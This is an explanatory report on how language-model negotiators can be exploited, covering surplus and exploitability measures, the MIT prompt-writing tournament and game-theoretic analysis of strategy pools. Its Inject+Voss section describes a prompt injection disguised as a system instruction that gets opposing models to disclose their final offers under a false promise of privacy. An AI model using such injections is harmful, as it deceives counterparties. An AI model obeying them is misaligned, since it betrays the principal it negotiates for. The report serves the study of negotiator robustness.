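# Searching for strategies that exploit language-model negotiators

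## What it means to exploit an AI negotiator, and how it is measured

A language-model negotiator is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to bargain over a price or a contract for a person or a firm. It reads the other side's messages, writes replies, and makes or accepts offers. Companies have started to rely on such programs. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes firms that hand many simultaneous negotiations to language models, and cites Walmart as a retailer whose automated systems conclude binding contracts.

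An AI negotiator may hold thousands of conversations using the same model and instructions, so the other side, such as a supplier, can try one approach after another until one reliably brings better terms. Researchers now do the same to find out how badly a negotiator can do against someone trying to beat it. They use prompt-writing competitions, automated searches and opponents trained against one particular negotiator. In this report, the target is the negotiator under attack, and its counterpart is whoever bargains with it. An attacker is a counterpart whose strategy has been optimised against that target.

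### One price and two private limits

The simplest case has one seller, one buyer, one item and a single price to settle. Suppose the item costs the seller 40 to supply and is worth 80 to the buyer. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers in one of its tests, where the item is a day's rental of a computer chip. Each side knows its own number and has to guess the other's.

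The two numbers are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. The seller should refuse any price below 40, and the buyer any price above 80. Any price in between leaves both at least as well off as having no deal. Negotiation researchers call this range the zone of possible agreement.

A party's surplus is what it gains compared with having no deal. At a price $p$, the seller's surplus is $p - 40$ and the buyer's is $80 - p$. If they fail to agree, both get zero. A price of 60 gives each side 20. A price of 30 gives the buyer 50 and the seller minus 10, which makes it a loss-making deal that the seller should have walked away from. In both deals the surpluses add up to 40, because the price only moves money from one party to the other.

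Sometimes no price suits both sides. If the item were worth only 35 to the buyer, any deal would lose money for at least one side, and the right outcome would be no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, made a third of their test negotiations like this, which is a good way to check whether a model can end a negotiation without a deal.

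### Hard bargaining and loss-making deals

A buyer who gets the price down to 45 has done very well, and one who gets it down to 30 has done even better, but the seller's mistake, if there is one, differs in kind between the two cases and not just in size.

Whether a seller should accept 45 depends on how much the buyer would pay, which the seller cannot see. If the buyer would have left at 46, then 45 was a fine price, but if the buyer would have paid 70, the seller gave away 25. A sensible seller can end up at 45 through bad luck or a good bluff. The seller can tell that accepting 30 is a mistake without guessing about the buyer, because its instructions state that its cost is 40. Game theorists call accepting 30 a dominated choice because refusing would have been better whatever the buyer was thinking.

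The line between the two doesn't depend on honesty, since a buyer can get a price of 45 by lying or 30 by asking politely. It does depend on the payoffs being complete. A real firm might sell below cost to win a customer it hopes to keep, but the games in this literature leave out such motives, so a price below 40 is always a loss.

Evaluators choose how heavily to count a loss-making deal. Wang and colleagues count the actual loss, so a price of 30 scores minus 10. Bergemann and colleagues' formal definition assigns a payoff of minus infinity, on the view that an agent that breaks its reservation value has failed at the most basic level, whatever it earns elsewhere. The actual loss seems more informative for a firm that can absorb a small one. A firm that expects its agent to keep to a hard limit will prefer the stricter definition.

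### Average-case deal quality

Most evaluations of negotiators measure average-case deal quality, the target's mean result against ordinary counterparts that nobody has optimised against it. Write $\pi$ for the target's policy (its way of choosing the next message and offer, given everything so far), $\phi$ for a counterpart's strategy, and $S_T(\phi, \pi)$ for the target's expected surplus when the two meet. Then

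$$\text{average-case deal quality} = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim D}\,[S_T(\phi, \pi)],$$

where $D$ is some collection of ordinary counterparts.

Agreement rates and joint gains do not measure what each party got. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models. Of these, 98.9% ended in agreement, and the pairs realised 95.4% of the joint gain available to them, before counting losses from delay. In the running example, a sale at 30 is an agreement and realises the whole joint gain of 40, so both figures would be 100% even if every seller sold at 30.

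One party's own surplus is therefore the thing to look at. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each against scripted counterparts whose reservation values and decision rules the researchers knew. They split expected surplus into two factors:

$$\text{expected surplus} = P(\text{deal}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{surplus} \mid \text{deal}].$$

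The models differed mainly on the second factor. On the first, all of them except GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, closed more than 93% of the possible deals. On the second, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured about 52% of the available gain and Claude Opus 4.6 about 69%, with nearly the same deal rate. On the range from 40 to 80, that is the difference between selling at about 61 and at about 68.

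One of the scripted counterparts in this benchmark is labeled "adversarial". It bargains hard and sends pressuring messages, and most models did worst against it. But all 13 models faced the same script, with no adjustment for their individual weaknesses, so even these results measure average-case performance.

### Best response, worst-case surplus and exploitability

An attacker does not come out of a random draw. Somebody chose its strategy because it works on this target. The strategy that works best is the best response:

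$$\phi^{*}(\pi) = \arg\max_{\phi}\; S_A(\phi, \pi),$$

where $S_A$ is the attacker's expected surplus, averaged over the chance in the target's replies and over any private values that vary between negotiations. Wang and colleagues state their attacker's aim in this form, for an automatic search whose only feedback is profit.

The definition assumes that the target stays the same while the attacker looks for weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that this helps the attacker a great deal, because fixing one side turns a two-player game into a one-player optimisation problem that general-purpose learning methods can be applied to. The attacker only needs to observe what the target does and needs no access to its inner workings. A company's negotiating agent fits this description fairly well, since its weights are frozen and its instructions stay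 the same.

A best response must also use only information a real counterpart could have. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps the opponent's hidden cards out of its search for best responses in poker and other games. This rule is harder to enforce in price negotiation. If the seller's cost is 40 in every trial, as in Wang and colleagues' test, a strategy selected over many trials can settle on prices that suit that cost even though nobody disclosed it.

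Two quantities describe how much damage a well-chosen strategy can do. The target's worst-case surplus is its expected surplus against the counterpart that is worst for it:

$$W(\pi) = \min_{\phi}\; S_T(\phi, \pi).$$

Exploitability is how much more a counterpart can extract with a strategy chosen against the target than with an ordinary strategy $\phi_0$:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\phi}\; S_A(\phi, \pi) - S_A(\phi_0, \pi).$$

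If an ordinary buyer gets 20 from the seller and the best response gets 35, the seller's exploitability is 15. (Regret, which the analysis of a fixed strategy pool uses, compares a strategy with an equilibrium mix of opponents instead of a single target.)

Game theory has an older definition of exploitability, which *ApproxED* (2023) states in general terms as how much players can gain by changing strategy on their own. Timbers and colleagues work with two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and perfect play guarantees a definite value $v^{*}$. A player's shortfall is $v^{*}$ minus what it gets against its best-responding opponent. Bargaining with private values can have many equilibria, so there is no single $v^{*}$, and an ordinary counterpart $\phi_0$ has to serve as the baseline instead. A timid $\phi_0$ makes every target look more exploitable than a tough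 one does.

Negotiation also differs from poker in that both parties lose out if they fail to agree. A counterpart can always refuse to deal, which leaves the target with zero, so no target's worst-case surplus can be above zero, however well it bargains. A seller who never accepts less than 40 already reaches that maximum, and so does a seller who rejects every offer. Timbers and colleagues make a similar complaint about chess, where a strong player with one losing line and a player that always resigns are equally exploitable by the formal definition. Worst-case surplus is good for detecting loss-making deals, but exploitability is needed to rank targets that never make one.

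### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers report the damage as the attacker's mean surplus, the target's mean surplus, and the rate of loss-making deals. When every negotiation ends in a deal, the two surpluses sum to 40, so either one determines the other. This no longer holds when some negotiations fail, because both sides then get zero. Suppose a buyer insists on 30 and the seller gives in half the time. The buyer averages half of 50, which is 25, and the seller averages half of minus 10, which is minus 5. Compared with an agreement at 60, the buyer's surplus rises only from 20 to 25, while the seller's falls from 20 to minus 5.

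The table sets this buyer beside three others, all facing the same imaginary seller.

| Buyer's price, and how often the seller accepts | Buyer's mean surplus | Seller's mean surplus | Loss-making deals, as a share of all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, always | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 45, always | 35 | 5 | 0% |
| 39, four times in five | 32.8 | −0.8 | 80% |
| 30, half the time | 25 | −5 | 50% |

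The most dangerous buyer depends on the measure. The buyer who pays 45 has the highest attacker surplus, the one who pays 30 leaves the target with the lowest surplus, and the one who pays 39 has the highest rate of loss-making deals. An attacker interested only in profit would choose to pay 45. A researcher who looked only at that attacker's record would find no loss-making deals, even though this seller accepts 30 half the time.

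The same thing happens with real models. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, two sides divide 100 and each has a cost of 30, so any agreement shares out a surplus of 40. Against attackers optimised separately for each target, Kimi-K2 let its attacker average 42.40 and ended with −2.40 itself, while GPT-5.2 let its attacker average 39.10 and ended with −13.10. GPT-5.2 therefore ranks slightly better than Kimi-K2 on attacker surplus but much worse on its own surplus. Kimi-K2's two figures add up to 40, so every negotiation ended in a deal. GPT-5.2's add up to 26, which is what 13 deals in 20 negotiations would produce. It refused more often, but lost about 20 on average when it did agree.

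In the price example, a buyer can gain more than 40 only if the seller sells below cost. An average attacker surplus above 40 therefore proves that the seller made some deals at a loss, but such deals can also occur when the average is below 40.

The rate of loss-making deals is easy to interpret, but it ignores the size of each loss, so a price of 39 counts as much as a price of 5. The rate also depends heavily on the opponent. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 met each other as both buyer and seller. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a loss in 2.3% of negotiations, averaged over its five buyers. Against one buyer, OpenAI's o3, the rate was 11.5%, which is five times the average, so all of GPT-4.1's losses in these cases came from that pairing. o3 bargained harder than the other buyers, though nobody had optimised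 it against GPT-4.1.

### What a search can prove

Had the tournament left out o3, GPT-4.1 would have had a clean record as a seller in those cases, and the record would have been misleading. Every search for exploits has this problem. The best response is a maximum over all possible strategies, including every message a counterpart could write, and nobody can try them all. For any strategy $\phi$ that somebody does try,

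$$S_A(\phi, \pi) \le \max_{\phi'} S_A(\phi', \pi) \quad \text{and} \quad S_T(\phi, \pi) \ge \min_{\phi'} S_T(\phi', \pi).$$

If a buyer leaves the seller with an average surplus of minus 5, the seller's worst-case surplus must be minus 5 or lower. Even if a hundred buyers all end up paying 60, the next one could still pay less.

Even a positive finding needs enough negotiations to support it. The buyer that offers 30 gets either 50 or nothing, so over 20 negotiations chance alone can move its average by about 11 in either direction. Some of the winning strategy's score in a large search is also due to luck, because the search picked it for scoring high. Scoring it again in new negotiations against the same target removes this bias.

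A good record against ordinary opponents is weak evidence that no exploit exists. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against it and still lose to amateurs. Gleave and colleagues had earlier beaten simulated robots in a similar way, with opponents that trained for less than 3% as long as their victims.

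Failed searches are harder to interpret, because the search itself may have been too weak. Timbers and colleagues could beat an early version of a chess program but not later versions, which had trained for longer but were still modest players. The researchers suspect that their attacker, which started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. A search for a profitable buyer could stall in the same way if every strategy it tried brought the same 60.

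The choice of search method also matters, because a method that finds nearly all of one player's weakness can miss about a third of another's. Timbers and colleagues tested two methods on poker players simple enough that the exact best response is known. Against a player that always calls, their own learned attacker found 69% of the possible winnings and an older poker-specific method found 99%. Against a player that moves at random, the learned attacker found 99% and the older method 65%.

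A failed search shows only that a particular method, with a given number of candidate strategies and a given number of negotiations for each, found nothing better. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring a target's strength by how much training it takes to beat it. Comparing two negotiators this way is fair only if both searches had the same budget, and the result means more if the same search has already succeeded against another target.

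## An open competition in writing negotiation prompts: the MIT tournament

People can search for strong negotiating strategies by writing them, trying them out and revising them. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran an open competition of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in early 2025 and describe it in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Each entrant wrote a prompt, a set of plain-English instructions telling a language model how to negotiate. The organisers then had each entrant's agent bargain with every other entrant's.

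The MIT tournament's format comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited experts to submit strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Axelrod played the strategies against one another and found that "nice" ones, which never betray first, did well. Bargaining programs have competed in a similar tournament since 2010 (Baarslag, 2022, *Results from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2020)*). The MIT contest required no programming, and about a fifth of the entrants had no background in computer science.

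### Two rounds of prompts and 180,098 negotiations

The tournament had 278 participants. The 254 who entered the preliminary round could first use a practice environment, where their own agents negotiated with each other over a used lamp. Each then submitted one prompt for a scenario they had not seen, the sale of a used table. After getting their results, entrants had five days to revise their prompts, with a rental contract added to the practice environment. The final round had 197 prompts and three scenarios: the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Since an agent might play either side in any of them, the organisers told entrants to write instructions for any role.

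Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with little randomness in its replies. The organisers told the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation, gave it a role and private information, and added the entrant's text. This setup makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the prompts, but all the findings come from one small model that is now old.

The final was a round-robin in which each pair of the 197 finalists met twice in every scenario, swapping roles, for 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per scenario. Across the three final scenarios and the preliminary round, which had 64,262 negotiations, the tournament ran 180,098 in total. Each finalist played 392 negotiations per scenario, and the rankings settled after about 200.

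### How the organisers scored the agents

In the chair scenario, the buyer could get a similar chair from a store for \$120, and the seller could sell the chair back to a store for \$40. These are the two reservation values, so any agreement divides \$80 between the parties. The value an agent claimed was its surplus, meaning the difference between the agreed price and its reservation value, or zero if there was no deal.

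The two contracts covered several issues, which mattered to the parties to different degrees. An agent could therefore concede an issue that mattered little to it to gain one that mattered more, which negotiation researchers call logrolling. Each agent earned up to 3,500 points for the terms it got, or 500 if the talks failed. Value created was the sum of both agents' points.

The organisers also counted messages, to reward quick agreements, and measured how satisfied each agent's counterpart was. The counterpart's model answered a questionnaire designed for people, with questions about fairness, the relationship, the outcome and the process. To check this measure, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read transcripts involving human negotiators and guess how those people had answered the questionnaire. The guesses correlated with the real answers at 0.58 across 228 cases, so a model can roughly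 predict how a person would rate a negotiation.

The tournament had category prizes as well as an overall winner. The University of Georgia School of Law, for example, announced that its student Allison Brown had written the first-place prompt for value created.

Value created measures little besides how often an agent reached a deal. In the employment scenario, pairs that agreed earned about 4,290 points together, with a standard deviation of only 87, while pairs that failed to agree earned 1,000. At these values, an agent with the scenario's highest deal rate, 84%, should average about 3,764, and one with the lowest, 44%, should average about 2,448. The highest and lowest recorded averages were 3,772 and 2,457. Nearly all pairs that agreed therefore seem to have found about equally good terms, and agents seem to have differed in how often they agreed at all. Vaccaro and colleagues instead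 attribute the gap between agents to a difference in skill at finding mutually beneficial terms.

Satisfaction followed the same pattern. After a deal in the chair scenario, agents rated their counterparts at about 5.7, with a standard deviation of 0.15, even though prices varied widely. The overall average of 4.96 implies a rating of about 3.4 when talks failed. An agent that gave away its whole surplus would probably have reported nearly the same satisfaction as one that bargained well, so these ratings are a poor way to detect exploitation.

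Some agents accepted loss-making deals, although the summary statistics don't show how often. In the table scenario, agents that reached a deal gained about \$50 on average, so each deal divided about \$100 between the two parties. If every price had fallen between the parties' limits, the standard deviation of the gains could not have been more than \$50. It was \$63, so some agents must have agreed to terms worse than walking away.

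### Warmth and dominance

To learn which kinds of instructions worked, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious price. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and agreement with the model was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

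They then estimated how each outcome varied with the two ratings:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{warmth} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{dominance} + \varepsilon,$$

using a logistic version of the equation for whether the agents reached a deal. In the three final scenarios, each extra point of warmth went with an increase of about 0.01 in the log-odds of a deal. For a prompt rated 50 points warmer, that would raise a deal rate of 68% to roughly 78%. Dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate in any scenario.

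The next table gives the estimated effect of a 50-point higher rating on value claimed, in dollars for the two sales and in points for the two contracts. Figures in italics are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +6 | −6 | *−1* | *+0.5* |
| Chair | +3 | *−1* | +3 | +4 |
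| Employment | +112 | −33 | *+26* | +28 |
| Rental | +226 | −90 | *−17* | *+10* |

Warm agents earned more in all four scenarios, but only because they reached more deals. When they reached one, they usually got worse terms than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms in the chair and employment scenarios and showed no clear advantage in the other two.

Warmth's effect on value created also came almost entirely from its effect on the deal rate. A prompt 50 points warmer was associated with 338 more joint points in the employment scenario and 522 more in the rental one. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the effect of warmth on joint points was close to zero.

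These effects are small in any single negotiation, where the two ratings together explain 1% or less of the variation in value claimed. They matter more for an agent's average over hundreds of negotiations, where a \$3 gain on the chair is about two-thirds of the standard deviation between agents.

Two entries illustrate the ratings. "The Art of the Deal", rated 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, had instructions to lie, threaten and never show weakness. In one negotiation it demanded \$140 for the chair, and the buyer left for the store. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the study's publication in the journal *PNAS*. "Therapist 2.0", rated 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, combined sympathetic listening with extreme opening prices and did well on deals, value and satisfaction.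 It once sold the chair for \$126, with a small cushion included, to a buyer who could have paid \$120 at the store.

Warmth may not help a negotiator built today, because its advantage in this tournament depended on how often talks broke down. About a third of the final-round negotiations ended without a deal, although a profitable one was always available, so an agent could gain a lot just by keeping the other side talking. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models rarely fail in this way. With so few breakdowns left to prevent, the worse terms that warm agents accept could easily outweigh the extra deals. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports another limit from Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, which is that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it.

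The estimates also come from prompts that entrants chose to write, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. For example, one of the coldest entries consisted of a single instruction to be the worst negotiator possible. An experiment in which the researcher assigns warmth avoids this problem, and Vaccaro presented one at a March 2025 summit of the Program on Negotiation, a research consortium based at Harvard. Her chatbots bargained with people and were also compared with human negotiators. In the preliminary results, instructions to be warm raised the counterpart's satisfaction but worsened the chatbot's own outcomes, and instructions to be dominant did the reverse. Chatbots given both instructions did better on both measures than chatbots given neither.

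A counterpart's warmth matters more to an agent's score than the agent's own. In the rental scenario, facing a counterpart rated 50 points warmer added about 325 points to the score, compared with 226 for being that much warmer oneself. Part of the gain again came from a higher deal rate, but the terms were also better, by 84 points in negotiations that ended in a deal. These gains are a reason to suspect that warm agents are more exploitable, though averages over ordinary opponents cannot show whether they are.

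In the preliminary round's table scenario, warmth had helped and dominance had made no clear difference, but the 157 people who competed in both rounds made their prompts colder and more dominant on average for the final. They had seen how their own agents did, but not the pattern across all 254 prompts, which took a regression to find.

### NegoMate: preparing before each negotiation

The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to work through a long private analysis before bargaining. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, has a model write out intermediate steps before answering. Many later models reason before answering by default, so the same prompt might help them less than it helped GPT-4o-mini, which does not do this at length unless asked.

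The analysis had nine parts. NegoMate had to define its role, rank its goals, weigh each issue, and set an acceptable range and a walk-away point. It also had to consider what the other side probably wanted and compare several approaches. It then condensed the analysis into a short plan with an opening stance, main arguments, planned concessions, a target and a bottom line. It was also instructed to hide the analysis from its counterpart and to let the counterpart name a price first.

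In one published negotiation, NegoMate was selling the chair. It could accept as little as \$40, the store's price, but while preparing, it set itself a minimum of \$100. The buyer opened at \$80, moved to \$100 and then went back down to \$90. NegoMate then responded inconsistently, accepting \$100 in one message and asking for \$110 in the next, but the two settled on \$100, which gave NegoMate \$60 of the \$80 surplus. The self-imposed minimum seems to have helped, since a seller that uses \$40 as its minimum has much more room to give way.

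NegoMate came first in points earned on the contracts, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created. Vaccaro and colleagues credit it with securing highly favourable terms, but a high deal rate could account for much of its score. In the employment scenario, the best average any agent achieved was 1,882 points. An agent would get the same average by closing 84% of its negotiations and taking exactly half the points in each deal, so topping that ranking required closing many deals but not getting better terms than the other side.

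The result also does not isolate the effect of preparation. NegoMate's prompt differed from its rivals' in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that they did not systematically test chain-of-thought prompting or other AI-specific techniques. Running the same prompt without the analysis would test the effect directly.

### Inject+Voss: getting the other side to disclose its offers

Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, relied on a weakness of language models. Its creator, Taivo Pungas, is an executive at Pactum, which sells negotiation software that Walmart has used with its suppliers. In his account on the company's website, *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas concludes that language models need conventional software around them to check limits and calculations. That may well be right, but Pactum has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and Pungas gives no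 success rates for the tactics he tried.

He searched by trial and error, typing prompts into a text box. The organisers surrounded his prompt with instructions that he could not see and that often overrode it, and he struggled even to make his agent send a fixed message word for word. Two early ideas failed. He tried to convince other agents that they had already offered him a good price, and he tried to trigger behaviour that models learn in safety training.

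Two other tactics worked better. When he claimed to have lost the other agent's offers and asked for a reminder, the agent often came close to revealing its limit. He also had some success repeatedly proposing slightly worse terms and adding silly extras, such as bags of chips or wedding invitations, to keep the conversation going. This could bring an agent down to the minimum it would accept.

The final prompt, Inject+Voss, developed the request for a reminder into a prompt injection, a message that gets a model to treat an outsider's text as an instruction. The agent first raised every term by name, because Pungas had noticed that talks often failed when some terms never came up. It then sent a message, made to look like an instruction from the system running the negotiation, that asked the other agent to list its planned offers, including its final one, and falsely promised to keep the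 answer private. If the other agent complied, Inject+Voss accepted the final offer on the list. Otherwise, it answered each offer with "How am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation author Chris Voss, and held out until the other agent had repeated the same offer five times.

Pungas later learned that the competition software passed the other side's messages to each model in the format normally used for a user's requests, which helps to explain why the tactic worked. Chat models are trained to do what users ask, and here the "user" was an opponent. A person would probably find it strange if the other side asked for a list of planned concessions, but GPT-4o-mini often supplied one, and Pungas found that models tended to stick to what they had disclosed.

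In a published example, a buyer offered \$100 for the chair. After the injected message, it revealed that it would go to \$110 and finally to \$120, the store's price. Inject+Voss accepted \$120 and took the entire \$80 surplus. The buyer ended up as well off as with no deal, so a count of loss-making deals would not include this one.

Pungas says he won first place for most value claimed, but the supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues' paper ranks Inject+Voss second on that measure. The prize ranking and the paper's ranking may combine the scenarios differently, though neither source explains the discrepancy.

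Inject+Voss did much worse overall because it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. Vaccaro and colleagues infer that the other agents found negotiating with it deeply unsatisfactory. Failed talks are a likelier explanation, because ratings hardly varied once agents had reached a deal, and an agent that rejects almost everything until it has heard it five times will often fail to reach one. Either way, a real counterpart that cares only about its own profit would ignore the satisfaction score and look at the value claimed.

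### From the best average to the worst opponent

A round-robin ranks agents by their results against the whole field. If $s_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s mean surplus against agent $j$, and there are $n$ agents, then agent $i$'s score for value claimed is

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_{ij}.$$

The agent with the highest score may not be the best response to any particular opponent. Suppose agent A earns 40 against each of three opponents, while agent B earns 80 against the first and 10 against each of the other two. Agent A wins with an average of 40 to B's 33, but a supplier bargaining with the first opponent would earn twice as much by copying B. The ranking also depends on who enters, since B would win if the field included enough copies of the first opponent.

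Axelrod's tournaments show the same thing. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player that always betrays would earn more than Tit for Tat against an opponent that always cooperates. "Nice" strategies succeeded in both competitions, but for different reasons. Axelrod's players met repeatedly, so betrayal could bring retaliation, whereas each MIT negotiation was a separate encounter in which the agents had no memory of earlier ones. Warmth helped in the MIT negotiations because it kept the other side from leaving.

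Vaccaro and colleagues do not report each agent's worst opponent, but anyone with the full table of pairings could look it up. For a target $i$, the lowest surplus it got against any rival is $\min_j s_{ij}$, and the rival that earned the most from it is the one with the highest $s_{ji}$. Taking the average rival as the ordinary counterpart, a rough estimate of the target's exploitability is

$$\hat{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} s_{ji} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_{ji}.$$

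The researchers promised to release all the transcripts, outcomes and prompts once a journal accepted the paper, and those files would be enough for the calculation.

The estimate would be noisy, however, because each pair met only twice per scenario. Single results in the chair negotiation had a standard deviation of about \$31, with \$80 at stake. Among 196 rivals, a few will have done very well against any given target by luck. One remedy is to check whether the most damaging rival in the chair negotiation also did unusually well against the same target in the two contract negotiations. Another is to replay the ten most profitable rivals against each finalist 50 times. That would take 98,500 chair negotiations and cost less than \$100 at the model prices the researchers list.

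Even a precise figure would describe only the worst of 196 rivals, written by entrants who had never seen the target's prompt. In practice, they could test only against agents they had written themselves. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the model was the only part of a rival that every entrant knew how to attack. Pungas's injection was closer to an attack on the model than on any particular entry, which is why he could develop it against his own test agents and still have it work on other entrants' prompts.

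A contest run by the investment firm Paradigm comes closer to a search for a best response. Entrants write a prompt for an agent that divides books, hats and balls with one fixed opponent over ten games, and they can keep trying. On one version of the leaderboard, the leader had a mean score of 93.4% after 61 attempts, and the third-place entrant had 91.3% after six. If the leaderboard shows each person's best attempt, some of that small lead may be luck from making more attempts.

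## A fixed pool of strategies analysed as a game

The MIT ranking depended partly on who entered, because every rival counted equally towards an agent's average. Game theory offers another weighting, based on how often players trying to earn as much as possible would choose each rival. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues at the University of Michigan, applied this idea to language-model negotiators. The researchers put language models in a pool with hand-written bargaining programs and programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). They then treated the choice among these negotiators as a game.

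### Dividing items when delay is costly

In the Michigan study, two parties divide a set of items instead of settling a price. Each party knows what the items are worth to itself but not what they are worth to the other side. Delay reduces the value of a deal to both parties, and each has an outside option if the talks fail.

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) describe a closely related game in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*. Players take turns, and on each turn a player can accept the other's latest offer, walk away, or propose a new division. A player making a proposal may also reveal whether its outside option is good or poor. The full set of items has the same total value to both players, but they can value individual items differently.

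Suppose the items are a hat and two books. Player A values the hat at 6 and each book at 2, while player B values the hat at 2 and each book at 4, so the set is worth 10 to each. If A takes the hat and B takes the books, they get 6 and 8, a total of 14. The opposite division gives them 4 and 2, a total of 6. Smithline and colleagues therefore measured joint welfare as well as individual success. They also measured whether divisions were envy-free, meaning that neither player prefers the other's share. The first division is envy-free. If A took the hat and one book, B would envy A, because B values A's share at 6 and the remaining book at 4.

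Delay changes what counts as a loss-making deal. In Konicki and colleagues' rules, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A deal in round $\rho$ pays a party

$$\gamma^{\rho-1} \times \text{value of its items},$$

and a failure in the same round pays

$$\gamma^{\rho} \times \text{value of its outside option}.$$

A party that walks away therefore has its payoff discounted for one more round than a party that accepts. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and A offers B a single book, worth 4 to B. If B's outside option is worth 4, walking away yields 3.6, so accepting is better. If the outside option is worth 5, walking away yields 4.5, so accepting is worse.

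A counterpart that refuses to concede can also hurt a negotiator that never accepts a bad offer, because the negotiator may take too long to leave. With an outside option worth 5, B gets 4.5 by leaving in the first round but only about 2.95, roughly a third less, by arguing until the fifth round and then leaving.

### Language models and simple programs in one pool

Four programs in the pool followed simple hand-written rules. One, called Tough, made an extreme demand and never moved from it. A second accepted any offer, a third walked away, and the fourth conceded on a fixed schedule. Two more programs were trained with reinforcement learning.

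These simple programs are useful because their behaviour is easy to understand. Tough makes only one demand, so a language model that does badly against it can't have been swayed by a clever argument or emotional appeal. If a model earns little against the program that accepts anything, it is not asking for enough.

Smithline and colleagues tested nine language-model variants, including OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o and models from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude families. All were available by early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The researchers also gave the models seven levels of instructions, with progressively more strategic guidance.

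The analysis calls each language-model agent a meta-strategy. An ordinary strategy is a plan for one particular negotiation, with known items and values. A language model reads a description of any such negotiation and produces a way of playing it, so choosing a model means choosing a method for generating strategies.

### From pairings to a payoff table

Language models can send too many possible messages for anyone to write out their negotiation game in full, but researchers can run negotiations and record what each side earns. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work that builds games from simulations in this way, in areas such as auctions, markets and cyber-security.

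The researcher has every strategy negotiate with every other strategy and with a copy of itself, over many sets of items and in both roles, and puts the average results in a table. The table below is an invented example and contains no results from the Michigan study. In it, Rigid never moves from a high demand, Flexible bargains and gives way under pressure, and Soft accepts anything. The joint surplus is 40 whenever the parties agree. Each number is the average surplus of the strategy named at the left of its row.

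| Invented example | Against Rigid | Against Flexible | Against Soft | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0 | 30 | 40 | 23.3 |
| Flexible | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Soft | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Two Rigid players never agree, so both get 0. When Rigid meets Flexible, Flexible gives way and keeps 10 of the 40.

Rigid has the best plain average, but more than half of that average comes from games against Soft, which nobody should choose because Flexible earns 10 more against every opponent in the table. Once players drop Soft, they choose between Rigid and Flexible, and each is the better reply to the other.

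A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For a symmetric equilibrium, both sides use the same mix of strategies. Let $p$ be the share of Rigid players. Against this mix, Rigid earns $30(1-p)$, and Flexible earns $10p + 20(1-p) = 20 - 10p$. Players will use both strategies only if they earn the same, so

$$30(1-p) = 20 - 10p, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

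Half the players are Rigid and half are Flexible, and each strategy earns 15 on average. Rigid no longer earns more than Flexible because it now meets another Rigid player half the time. A quarter of all negotiations pair two Rigid players and fail, which wastes a quarter of the joint gain. If everyone played Flexible, each player would earn 20, but any one player could then earn 30 by switching to Rigid.

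### Regret and the best-response graph

The regret of a strategy $s$ is how much less it earns than the equilibrium mix $\sigma^*$ when both face opponents drawn from that mix:

$$R(s) = u(\sigma^*, \sigma^*) - u(s, \sigma^*),$$

where $u(x, y)$ is the average payoff of $x$ against $y$. Rigid and Flexible both have zero regret in the invented game. Soft earns 5 against the equilibrium mix, so its regret is 10.

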